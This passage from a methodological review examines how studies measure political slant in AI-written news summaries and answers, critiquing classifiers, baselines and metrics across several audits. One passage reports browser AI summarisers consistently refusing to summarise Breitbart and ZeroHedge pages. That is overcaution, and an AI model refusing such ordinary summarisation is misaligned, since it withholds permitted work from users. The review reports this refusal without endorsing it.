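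The other approach was to have the largest model in each family compare the summaries in pairs and pick the fairest. For Llama, this reduced the equality gap and left the other measures about the same. Qwen barely changed, and Gemma improved on ratio fairness but got worse on most other measures. Huang and colleagues suspect that Gemma's judge was too small to follow the instructions well. In every family, the judge was also comparing its own summary with those of smaller models, and it may have preferred its own.

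The study reports all of these results as fairness scores rather than as left, centre and right shares. A lower equality gap could mean that the centre share rose, or that the right share fell and the left share rose while the centre share stayed the same. Repeating the table of left, centre and right shares for each prompt would be more useful to someone choosing a prompt.

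## Comparing each output with its own source

A researcher can avoid the one-third baseline by measuring how each output differs from a reference text. The reference may be the source article, a set of opinions whose sides are known, a human-written article on the same subject, or the source article with one name changed. Most of these comparisons still need a classifier, but some of its errors cancel out.

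### Summaries against the articles they summarise

The browser audit by Xia and colleagues is the largest comparison of this kind. In February and March 2026, their program opened each news page in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet and used the browser's own summary function. This produced 41,331 usable summaries of 13,777 political articles, three for each article. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the ideology of every article and summary on the same scale, from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right).

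On average, 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones got a less slanted summary, and 94.7% of neutral articles got a neutral one. Each summary is compared with its own article, which holds the topic, the outlet and the article's original slant constant.

The averages hide large differences between browsers. The table shows how often each one gave a slanted or partisan article a more neutral summary:

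| Type of article | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 34% | 30% | 21% |
| Right-leaning | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| Favourable to Democrats | 37% | 38% | 30% |
| Favourable to Republicans | 53% | 40% | 31% |
| Critical of Democrats | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| Critical of Republicans | 24% | 24% | 20% |

Only Edge softened right-leaning articles much more often than left-leaning ones. Its summaries were 16% left, 75% centre and 9% right, compared with 21%, 61% and 18% for the articles. Edge's summaries were the most neutral of the three sets, but 63% of those with a lean were left-leaning, up from 54% of the articles with a lean.

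All three browsers tempered praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them (41.2% versus 22.6% on average). For Democrats, the two figures were almost equal (34.9% and 33.3%). To find out why, Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles and their 60 summaries. They found that articles often praise a party through positive framing or one-sided quotation, which a summary easily loses. Criticism is more often the substance of the article, so a faithful summary has to keep it. They also found that articles critical of Republicans tend to focus solely on that criticism, while criticism of Democrats is often a side theme in an article that praises Republicans. In the full dataset, 27% of articles critical of Democrats also favoured Republicans, whereas 14% of those critical of Republicans also favoured Democrats.

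The sample is small, with five articles of each type. If praise is simply easier to remove than criticism, a browser should temper praise of both parties about equally often. In the table, Chrome and Comet do, with differences of one or two percentage points. Edge tempers praise of Republicans 16 points more often than praise of Democrats, so ease of removal alone does not explain Edge's results.

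Xia and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Edge from its wording. Comet reported that an article "argues" that blaming Trump for something is misleading, while Edge wrote that the same article "discusses whether" Trump is responsible. Edge usually introduces its text as a clear, concise summary, but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" in 6.6% of its summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of those of pro-Democratic ones.

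All three browsers tempered criticism of Democrats more often than criticism of Republicans, by 9 to 13 points. The explanation for this difference is harder to judge. Comparing only articles that criticise one party without praising the other would show how much of the difference comes from side themes.

Summaries can also add slant or emotion without adding any false information. Xia and colleagues read 159 articles with neutral sentiment whose three summaries were all negative. Typically, the summaries condensed the criticism and dropped the context that softened it. A news agency's cautious report of a dispute can become more one-sided this way, even if every sentence in the summary is accurate.

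The researchers had planned to include Breitbart and ZeroHedge, which may be among the outlets where softening matters most, but left them out of the audit because the browsers consistently refused to summarise their pages. The browsers also treat outlets differently when they refuse, and comparing articles with summaries cannot measure this.

### How much of the softening comes from the judge

The judge's instructions may account for some of the change. The judge had to rate the author's own framing and ignore views that the author "merely quotes, paraphrases, or describes". If a columnist writes, "This wage mandate will destroy jobs", the judge should label the column right-leaning. If the browser writes, "The columnist argues that the wage mandate will destroy jobs", the judge should label the summary neutral, because it only describes someone else's view. The reader still gets one side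 of the argument. The audit did not test how summaries affect readers, so it is unclear whether a softer label means a less persuasive text.

Random errors can also look like softening. If the judge wrongly labels a neutral article right-leaning and then labels its summary correctly, the browser seems to have removed a slant that was never there. Suppose the browsers changed nothing and the judge made the same kinds of error on articles and summaries. The overall shares would then stay the same, so as many texts would move from neutral to leaning as from leaning to neutral. In the audit, about 440 neutral articles per browser gained a lean, while about 1,650 leaning articles got a less slanted summary. Random error could therefore explain only about a quarter of the softening.

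The evidence for Comet is weaker. It gave about 1,080 leaning articles a more neutral summary, but the number of neutral texts rose by only 261, from 8,381 to 8,642. Even if every far-left and far-right article that moved shifted by only one step, nearly 600 neutral articles must have received summaries with a lean. A judge that rated borderline texts inconsistently would produce this much movement in both directions.

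Random error could also explain one of the audit's odder results. Browsers softened 62% of right-leaning articles from left-leaning outlets, but only 42% of those from centrist outlets. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% got right-leaning summaries and only 1% got left-leaning ones. Xia and colleagues suggest that the outlet's leaning may influence the summariser, or that the articles differ in content. But a right-leaning label on a *Guardian* article is also more likely to be a mistake than the same label on a Fox News article, because fewer *Guardian* articles lean right. If the judge mislabels an article as right-leaning and then labels its summary correctly, the browser will appear to have softened the article even if it didn't.

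A researcher can separate random error from real change by using one judge to sort the articles and another to measure the change. If the first judge mislabels an article, the second will usually label it correctly both before and after summarisation, so the article will show no change. Running the same judge twice on each article takes fewer resources, but it will not reveal errors that the judge repeats.

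In the validation sample of 25 articles and their 75 summaries, the judge agreed with a human annotator on ideology 80% of the time, about as often as two human annotators agreed with each other (79%). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and here weights rare and common labels equally, was only 0.47. Most disagreements were between neighbouring points on the five-point scale. These affect a three-class result only if they cross a class boundary, as confusing "centre" with "right" does and confusing "right" with "far right" does not.

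These figures pool articles and summaries. Measuring change requires separate figures for each, because a judge that misses slant more often in short texts will make any summariser look neutral.

### Articles written from a known mix of opinions

A researcher who writes or selects the source statements can label the input without a classifier. Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, gave models ten short interview statements on a topic such as immigration, each with an invented speaker's name, and asked for a news article. One, three, five, seven or nine of the statements were left-wing and the rest right-wing. Seven models wrote 10,850 articles on 31 topics, and GPT-4o labelled each article's headline, quotations and narrative.

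When the statements were evenly split, only 11% of the articles were neutral on average, ranging from 6.5% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 to 23.9% for Mixtral 8x7B. This resembles the shortage of centrist content in FairNews, but it is much less surprising because the prompt told the model that it was a journalist with no obligation to be neutral and could take any position.

Yoo and Shin checked whether the prompt had caused the bias by comparing each model's articles with an equal split of left, neutral and right. No model matched that split, and the models differed from one another, so they attributed the bias to the models. The differences between models support this conclusion, but the departure from an equal split does not, because a prompt that invites the writer to take sides would also produce few neutral articles.

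Their comparison of mirrored inputs needs no such baseline. It sets the cases where left-wing statements are in the minority against those where right-wing statements are:

persistence = share of left articles when left is the minority − share of right articles when right is the minority

If a model writes left-leaning articles 40% of the time when the left is outnumbered, and right-leaning articles 15% of the time when the right is outnumbered, its score is 0.25. A model that sides with each minority equally often scores 0, however many neutral articles it writes. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.254, GPT-3.5 scored 0.161 and Mistral Small scored 0.071, all toward the left. GPT-4o's score of −0.008 was indistinguishable from zero. These scores would still be distorted if the judge, GPT-4o, favoured one label. Labelling too many articles left, for example, would raise the left-leaning share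 and probably lower the right-leaning share.

The prompt required the model to quote the speakers without distorting their meaning, yet 33–38% of quotations put the speaker on the opposite side. For example, someone who had supported a higher minimum wage might appear in the article as an opponent. Of the distilled DeepSeek-R1's altered quotations, 67% turned a right-wing speaker into a left-wing one. For GPT-4o the figure was 52%, close to even.

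This test is much more specific than a label for a whole article, because every quotation has its own reference. It is also the part of the study that most needs checking by hand. Two people compared their own labels with GPT-4o's on 150 articles and found only seven disagreements in 450 items. But all 150 articles were about immigration and written by Qwen 2.5 72B, whereas in the main experiment GPT-4o also judged its own articles. Since the original statements are available, a reader could compare each quotation with the speaker's original words without using a political classifier.

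Summarisers seem to distort their sources far less often. An annotator working with Xia and colleagues found that 19 of 880 sentences from the browser summaries contradicted the source article. Eleven of the 19 were attribution errors, such as merging "A said X" and "B said Y" into a claim that both people said both things. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that results from article writing don't carry over to summaries. For balanced input, it is worth counting attribution errors separately, because a summary of three articles has more speakers to mix up.

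### Similarity to left and right coverage

Another way to avoid a political classifier is to measure whether a summary is closer to the left's or the right's coverage of the same event. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, used 1,018 events from AllSides, each with a left, a centre and a right article. Four models each wrote a neutral summary of the centre article. The researchers then embedded the summary and the other two articles, and calculated the summary's cosine similarity to the left article and to the right article.

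For most events, the two similarities were nearly equal. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the furthest right of the four models and GPT-4o mini the furthest left, but they differed by 0.005, about a seventh of a standard deviation, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The difference was statistically significant because of the large number of events, but a reader would be unlikely to notice it.

The comparison between models is fair because all four summarised the same centre articles. A summary's closeness to the right-leaning article is harder to interpret, because embeddings respond to everything in a text, including its length, level of detail and the people it names. If the right-leaning article on an event shares more facts with the centre article than the left-leaning one does, any faithful summary will be closer to the right-leaning article.

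Subtracting the centre article's own similarities to the left and right articles would remove much of the lean that comes from the source. Suppose the centre article has a similarity of 0.80 to the left article and 0.82 to the right one, and its summary scores 0.78 and 0.80. The summary is closer to the right article by 0.02, but so is the centre article, so the model has not shifted it toward either side. The study does not make this correction.

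The paper also reports that better summaries align more with the left. However, it treats high similarity to both sides as a sign of quality, and it describes the summaries with high similarity as closer to the right. The finding is best ignored because it contradicts this description.

### The model's own partisan summaries as a reference

Before these studies, Vijay and colleagues had compared each model's default summaries with its pro-Democratic and pro-Republican summaries of the same articles. Because the same model writes all three versions, its general style should not affect the result. Their polarisation index averaged −2.83 percentage points over five topics. A negative value means that the default summaries are harder to distinguish from the pro-Democratic ones than from the pro-Republican ones.

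| Model | Average index | Range across topics |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | −4.86 | −6.14 to −2.98 |
| PaLM 2 | −3.95 | −9.49 to −0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | −2.46 | −3.51 to −1.14 |
| Vicuna 7B | −0.04 | −0.96 to +1.33 |

Three of the models were on the Democratic side for every topic, while Vicuna was close to zero.

The study's short version gives an example using summaries of an article about hoax calls reporting shootings at schools in New Mexico. The default summary called for stricter gun laws in much the same words as the pro-Democratic one, while the pro-Republican summary focused on the police investigation. If the article did not contain this call for stricter laws, adding it to the default summary would be a clear fault.

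Most default summaries cannot have been so obviously partisan, because the classifiers, on average, correctly separated them from pro-Democratic summaries only 55.5% of the time and from pro-Republican ones 58.0% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. An index near zero could mean either that a model's default is halfway between the parties or that the model barely changed its writing when asked to take a side.

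The method needs no political training labels, but its results depend on the leaning of the source articles and on how distinctively the model imitates each party.

The pro-Democratic lean seems to contradict the mostly right-leaning results in FairNews, although Huang and colleagues cite this study as agreeing with theirs. Both findings could be true of the same summary. It might be closer to a model's Democratic version than to its Republican one and still contain phrases that a classifier trained on news articles associates with right-rated outlets.

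### Human articles as a reference

Trhlik and Stenetorp had models expand summaries into articles, the reverse of the usual task. They chose 2,100 human-written news articles that came with a short summary by a journalist or editor, 300 each on politics, business, sport, religion, LGBT issues, ecology and guns. Each of nine models wrote three 250-word articles from every summary, for a total of 56,700. The model was told to make one article left-wing and one right-wing, and the prompt for the third did not mention politics.

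The score for each article was the classifier's confidence in right minus its confidence in left, averaged over two classifiers. The measure of bias is the difference between the generated article and the human one:

shift = score of the generated article − score of the human article

If the human article scores 0.20 and the generated one −0.05, the shift is −0.25, a move to the left. An error that adds 0.10 to every text's score cancels out in the subtraction.

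When the prompt did not mention politics, most models trained to follow instructions shifted left, GPT-4 most of all. Base models, which have not had that training, shifted much less. This helps to rule out the possibility that the classifiers simply misclassified machine-written text as left-wing, because the base models should then have shifted as far. The classifiers could still be reacting to the polished style that instruction training produces. Trhlik and Stenetorp found the same general pattern when they repeated the analysis with five language models as judges, though each judge found a stronger lean in its own articles than in the whole set.

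Subtracting the source's score creates a new problem, because the shift depends on where the human articles start. If they average 0.10, slightly to the right, a model that always writes neutral articles will have an average shift of −0.10 and appear to lean left. Reporting the shift separately for left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning originals would show whether a model moves everything left or toward the middle.

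A model that expands a short summary into 250 words has to supply most of the detail itself, so the shift in leaning from source to output reflects what the model adds. Summarising mostly involves choosing what to leave out, so a model could easily lean in one task and not in the other.

### Changing only the politician's name

The strictest control is to change a single name. Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, took 157,648 articles that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced each name with the other throughout, and in further runs with Obama or Bush. Four summarisers, all older than today's chatbots, then summarised both versions. Any consistent difference between the summaries must come from the name, since the rest of the article is the same.

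One comparison used word counts instead of a left-right classifier. The three summarisers that write their own sentences used Trump's name less often than the other presidents' in the same articles. They were also less likely to write "the Trump administration" than, for example, "the Biden administration". Using "administration" less often presents the president more as an individual than as the head of a government. Most of the models associated the title "Vice President" with Biden, even in articles from 2021, when he was president. This association probably reflects old training data and not a political preference, because the models were trained to summarise using news from 2007 to 2015, and Biden was vice president for most of that period.

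Zhou and Tan explicitly decline to call the results anti-Trump. Word counts show that a model treats two names differently, but not which politician benefits. A summary that names Trump less often might play down one of his achievements or spare him some blame. Zhou and Tan also report most of their results as significance levels, and with this many articles even a tiny difference would be statistically significant.

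Name swaps can create false or strange articles too. A report on Biden's decades in the Senate makes no sense with Trump's name in it, and a model may summarise it differently as a result. Researchers can avoid this problem by using invented people. In the minimum-wage story, a researcher could describe the governor as a Democrat in one version of all three articles and as a Republican in the other, leaving the rest unchanged. The researcher should then remove the party from both summaries before classifying them, because otherwise any effect of the party's name on the classifier's labels becomes part of the result.

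### Two models with the same totals

Pairing each output with its source also reveals differences that overall shares conceal, even when the researcher compares those shares with a source baseline. Suppose two models each summarise the same 100 articles, of which 20 are left-leaning, 60 neutral and 20 right-leaning, and the classifier makes no mistakes:

| Source label | Model A's summaries: left / centre / right | Model B's summaries: left / centre / right |
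|---|---|---|
| Left (20) | 15 / 5 / 0 | 5 / 15 / 0 |
| Centre (60) | 0 / 60 / 0 | 10 / 50 / 0 |
| Right (20) | 0 / 5 / 15 | 0 / 5 / 15 |
| Total | 15 / 70 / 15 | 15 / 70 / 15 |

Both models turn 20 left-leaning, 60 neutral and 20 right-leaning articles into 15, 70 and 15, so any test based on totals will give them the same result. Model A makes a quarter of the articles on each side neutral and leaves the neutral ones alone. Model B makes three quarters of the left-leaning articles neutral but only a quarter of the right-leaning ones, and it gives ten neutral articles a left lean. Someone who reads mostly neutral reporting would be better off with model A.

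Xia and colleagues reduce such a table to one number, the partisan shift:

shift = (share of left articles made neutral − share of right articles made neutral) + (share of neutral articles made right − share of neutral articles made left)

A positive score means a move to the right. For immigration news in the audit, the score was (0.16 − 0.36) + (0.02 − 0.10), or −0.28, one of the largest leftward moves of any topic. Model A scores 0 and model B scores (0.75 − 0.25) + (0 − 0.17), or 0.33. The score correctly separates the two models, but model B's score indicates only a move to the right and hides the ten neutral articles that moved left, so it is safer to publish the whole table.

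A summary of balanced input has three sources, so it has no single source label. The researcher can instead build the table from sentences, matching each summary sentence to the source sentence it is based on and classifying both. The row totals then show selection, and changes in label from source to summary show framing. Sentences that combine material from both sides, such as "Supporters call the raise overdue, but restaurants expect layoffs", need a separate row.

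## Why tests that ask political questions can point the other way

Most tests that ask chatbots political questions find that the chatbots lean left, whereas most FairNews models wrote more right-leaning than left-leaning text. Both findings could be true of the same model. A model asked whether a state should raise its minimum wage has to supply the arguments itself. When it summarises three articles on the wage law, it only selects and rewords arguments that reporters and the people they quoted have already chosen. A model that favours the raise when asked could still give more space to a restaurant owner who opposes it than to a union leader who supports it, just because the right-leaning article contained more facts.

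The measurements could also create the conflict, because researchers who ask questions mostly use different labels, units and baselines from those who test summaries.

### Thirty words or a full answer

In 2026, the *Washington Post* asked six models thirty political questions each. It counted an answer as balanced if it included both left-leaning and right-leaning arguments. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had only left-leaning arguments. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. It was 50% even for Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab built on "conservative principles". Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave balanced answers 93% of the time.

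The *Post* also told the models to write no more than 30 words, at the reading level of a 14-year-old. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, removed these conditions step by step. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
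| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the standing instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

With the *Post*'s full instructions, the replication came close to the original results, so a difference in scoring doesn't fully explain the drop. The instruction "Do not give the essay a title" may have mattered more than the reading level, perhaps because the word "essay" suggests arguing for one side, but the difference between their effects was within the margin of error.

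The last row keeps only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. The percentages are consistent with five answers per question and 19 of the 30 questions remaining. If so, the eleven removed questions account for 36 of GPT-5.5's 51 one-sided answers in the third row. One of the removed questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which the *Post*'s method counts as balance, although most Republicans would probably not recognise that argument as theirs.

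The definition of "left" matters as much as the questions. Two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescored what appear to be the same 95 GPT-5.5 answers from the last row. In their scoring, 16% of the answers gave only left-leaning arguments, 73% showed at least some preference for the left-leaning side, and 67% were left of centre overall, most of them only moderately. For Claude Opus 4.8, the three figures were 0%, 30% and 16%. So at least GPT-5.5 still shows a mild left lean after accounting for the criticism of the *Post*'s test, although both judges come from the companies whose models they were judging.

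None of these percentages can be compared with a summary's leaning proportions. Almost any summary of balanced articles would count as balanced in the *Post*'s test, because it would contain at least one argument from each side. The ten-sentence wage summary would pass easily, even though a classifier could label it right-leaning as a whole.

### For and against a proposal

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) measured how far models' texts argued for or against each political issue, without labelling them left or right. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, they had six models write in Swedish about 107 issues, most of them proposals such as a wealth tax or a ban on burqas in public. Each model wrote about every issue using 77 writing tasks and three framings (neutral, favourable and unfavourable), for a total of 148,302 texts. Gemini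 2.5 Flash labelled the texts on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. The planned human coding of 540 texts to check these labels is unfinished.

With the neutral framing, most of GPT's texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 issues, while most of Grok's contained only supporting arguments on 50 issues. The "neutral" category combines texts that balance both sides (balance centre) with texts that only describe the issue or are unclear (no-signal centre).

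Models can support proposals from both sides of a debate, so support for one proposal doesn't establish a left or right leaning. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a proposal from the opposite side of the same debate. No model opposed the proposal in most of its texts on any issue. Part of this support seems to come from models arguing for whatever the prompt mentions, and the prompt's wording may encourage this. The paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro".

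Unlike the other models' support, Grok's depended on a proposal's political direction. It scored −0.46 on the third legal gender and +1.92 on the repeal. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.22, while the others averaged −0.03.

Bruinsma and colleagues then compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 issues:

distance = average of |model's position − party's position|

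All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) summarizes this result as the models usually landing in the middle of Swedish politics.

The distances are weak evidence for that. The parties' positions are always −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that scores 0 on every issue is at distance 1 from a party that always mildly agrees or disagrees, and at distance 2 from one that always completely agrees or disagrees. The model will look closest to the party with the mildest answers, whether that party is left, right or centre. GPT wrote so much neutral text that this could explain much of its ranking.

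To compare these results with summaries, a researcher would first have to recode each issue, for example by counting support for a wealth tax as left-leaning and support for lower income tax as right-leaning. The tasks that ask for a news article or a summary would be the closest match, although the model still has to supply the content. Differences between party systems would remain a problem. Bruinsma and colleagues report that all the models in the American study from which they took their writing tasks leaned toward the Democrats relative to the Republicans, but a text that is left of centre in the United States can be in the middle in Sweden.

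### What readers perceive

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and let American readers decide what counted as slanted. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people compared anonymous answers against each other, making 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each.

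*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that users perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Because members of both parties saw it, the result is hard to dismiss as Republican suspicion of technology companies. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's.

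In one answer, an Alibaba model wrote that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness" and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers saw the answer as left-leaning, but their judgement does not show whether they were reacting to the missing arguments, the wording or both. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, the answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often, and readers found them less biased and better. Hall cautions that a factually correct answer may not seem neutral, and that readers may accept an incorrect one as neutral.

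These ratings can't be converted into shares of left, centre and right text, but the method would work unchanged on summaries. Readers could compare two models' summaries of the same three articles, which would avoid the problem of using a classifier trained on news outlets.

### The language of Congress

For the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, tested 20 conversational models, all now superseded. One of the four methods compares their vocabulary with that of members of Congress. Rozado collected 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats use much more than Republicans in congressional remarks, and 1,000 that Republicans use much more. The models then wrote policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and Rozado calculated:

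score = divergence from Democrats − divergence from Republicans

The divergence (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how differently two speakers divide their usage among the phrases. If p and q are their shares for a phrase and m is the average of p and q, then:

divergence = ½ × sum of p log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ × sum of q log₂(q ÷ m)

Suppose there were only two phrases, "minimum wage" and "tax increases". Democrats use them in the ratio 80 to 20, Republicans 20 to 80 and a model 60 to 40. The model's divergence is 0.035 from the Democrats and 0.125 from the Republicans. Subtracting the second from the first gives a score of −0.09. A negative score means that the model's use of the phrases is closer to the Democrats'. All 20 conversational models scored below zero.

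As a check, Rozado applied the method to a million articles from 48 outlets, and the scores correlated at 0.80 with AllSides ratings. This shows that the method can rank outlets from left to right, but a score of zero may not be neutral. Rozado notes that the Democrats' phrases may be more common in everyday language. A model that Rozado had trained to be right-wing used only slightly more Republican than Democratic phrases, which fits that explanation.

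The topic also affects the method's score. "Minimum wage" is one of the Democratic phrases, so even a summary that sided with the restaurant owner would use Democratic vocabulary each time it named the law. Subtracting the score of the source articles would remove most of this effect.

Another of Rozado's methods is the most similar to the leaning proportions. GPT-4o mini labelled each policy recommendation left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and it labelled the recommendations of every conversational model mostly left-leaning. Like the summary labels, these labels place a whole text in one of three classes. But the models had no sources to follow, and a typical prompt asked how the United States could "refine its policies" on a topic, which invites proposals for government action.

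Rozado's models include Llama 3 8B and 70B, and FairNews includes later releases of the same two sizes. In FairNews, both wrote more right-leaning than left-leaning text. The difference in task could explain the contrast with Rozado's results, but so could the labelling. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often labelled neutral news articles left-leaning, while the FairNews classifier may err toward the right. The two studies could therefore give the same neutral paragraph opposite labels.

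Question-based tests don't always agree either. Rozado ranked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash as the two most biased of the 20 models and an early Grok as the second least biased. In the Stanford study, readers saw Google's models as the least slanted and models from xAI, Grok's developer, as the second most left-leaning. The studies used different model releases and different methods, so the reversal could have several causes.

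### The developers' own evaluations

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts, with five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. The model GPT-5 thinking grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) by checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. The older model o3 had the worst average score, 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

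Like the equality gap in FairNews, the score does not show which side a model favours. Of the five faults, only selective coverage closely matches what a summary test measures, and a researcher could grade summaries for it. OpenAI left web search out of the evaluation, although answers based on retrieved pages are ChatGPT's closest equivalent to a summary of supplied news. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is a poor guide to bias in the ones that do.

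Anthropic instead tests whether a model treats opposite requests equally. One prompt might ask for an essay defending a higher minimum wage, while its partner asks for an essay attacking it. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* describes 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The test remains in use, and in June 2026 Anthropic included a section on political even-handedness in a system card, the safety document for a new model.

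A model could score 100% on this test and still lean left whenever a user doesn't specify a side. The score also depends on what the judge counts as equal treatment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares its results with GPT-5's on a subsample of 250 prompts. The two judges differed most when grading Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response was polite and neutral but did not do what the prompt asked.

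Developers can also change the results without retraining a model. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic updated Claude's standing instructions to tell it to avoid unsolicited political opinions and use neutral terms. Researchers who access a model directly usually test it without these instructions, so their results may not match what users of the app see.

### With and without the articles

To connect the two kinds of test, a researcher could give the same models the same issues with and without balanced articles, and have the same people rate all the output. Comparing a question without articles to a summary of articles would change two things at once, so the experiment needs three conditions:

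1. The model answers a question, such as whether the state should raise its minimum wage to $17 an hour.
2. It answers the same question with a left, a centre and a right article supplied.
3. It summarises the three articles.

All the texts should be about the same length, because the *Post*'s word limit had a large effect. The issues should have substantial support on both sides. Before the raters see the texts, the researcher removes phrases such as "the articles report", which would reveal the condition. Raters from both political camps then label each text left, centre or right and count the arguments for each side. They also rate the source articles as a baseline.

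Suppose the source articles are even overall. The table shows the share of left labels minus the share of right labels, in percentage points, for three invented models:

| | Question only | Question with articles | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +40 | +5 | 0 |
| Model B | +40 | +35 | 0 |
| Model C | +40 | +35 | +30 |

All three models would look equally left-leaning in a question-based test. Model A follows its sources when it is given any. Model B leans left when someone asks for an answer but not when it summarises, so the two kinds of test would give different but correct results for it. Only model C would also lean left when summarising news.

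With 100 issues and four models, the raters would read 1,200 texts. With three raters per text, each taking a minute, this would take 60 hours in total. If the change in label from one condition to another has a standard deviation of 0.8 across issues (counting left as −1, centre as 0 and right as +1), its standard error is 0.08. Changes of more than about 16 points would be distinguishable from chance, which is enough to separate the three models in the table.

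The researcher should also run the FairNews classifier on all 1,200 texts. If the classifier labels the question-only answers right-leaning but the raters label them left-leaning, at least part of the conflict between the two kinds of test comes from the classifier.
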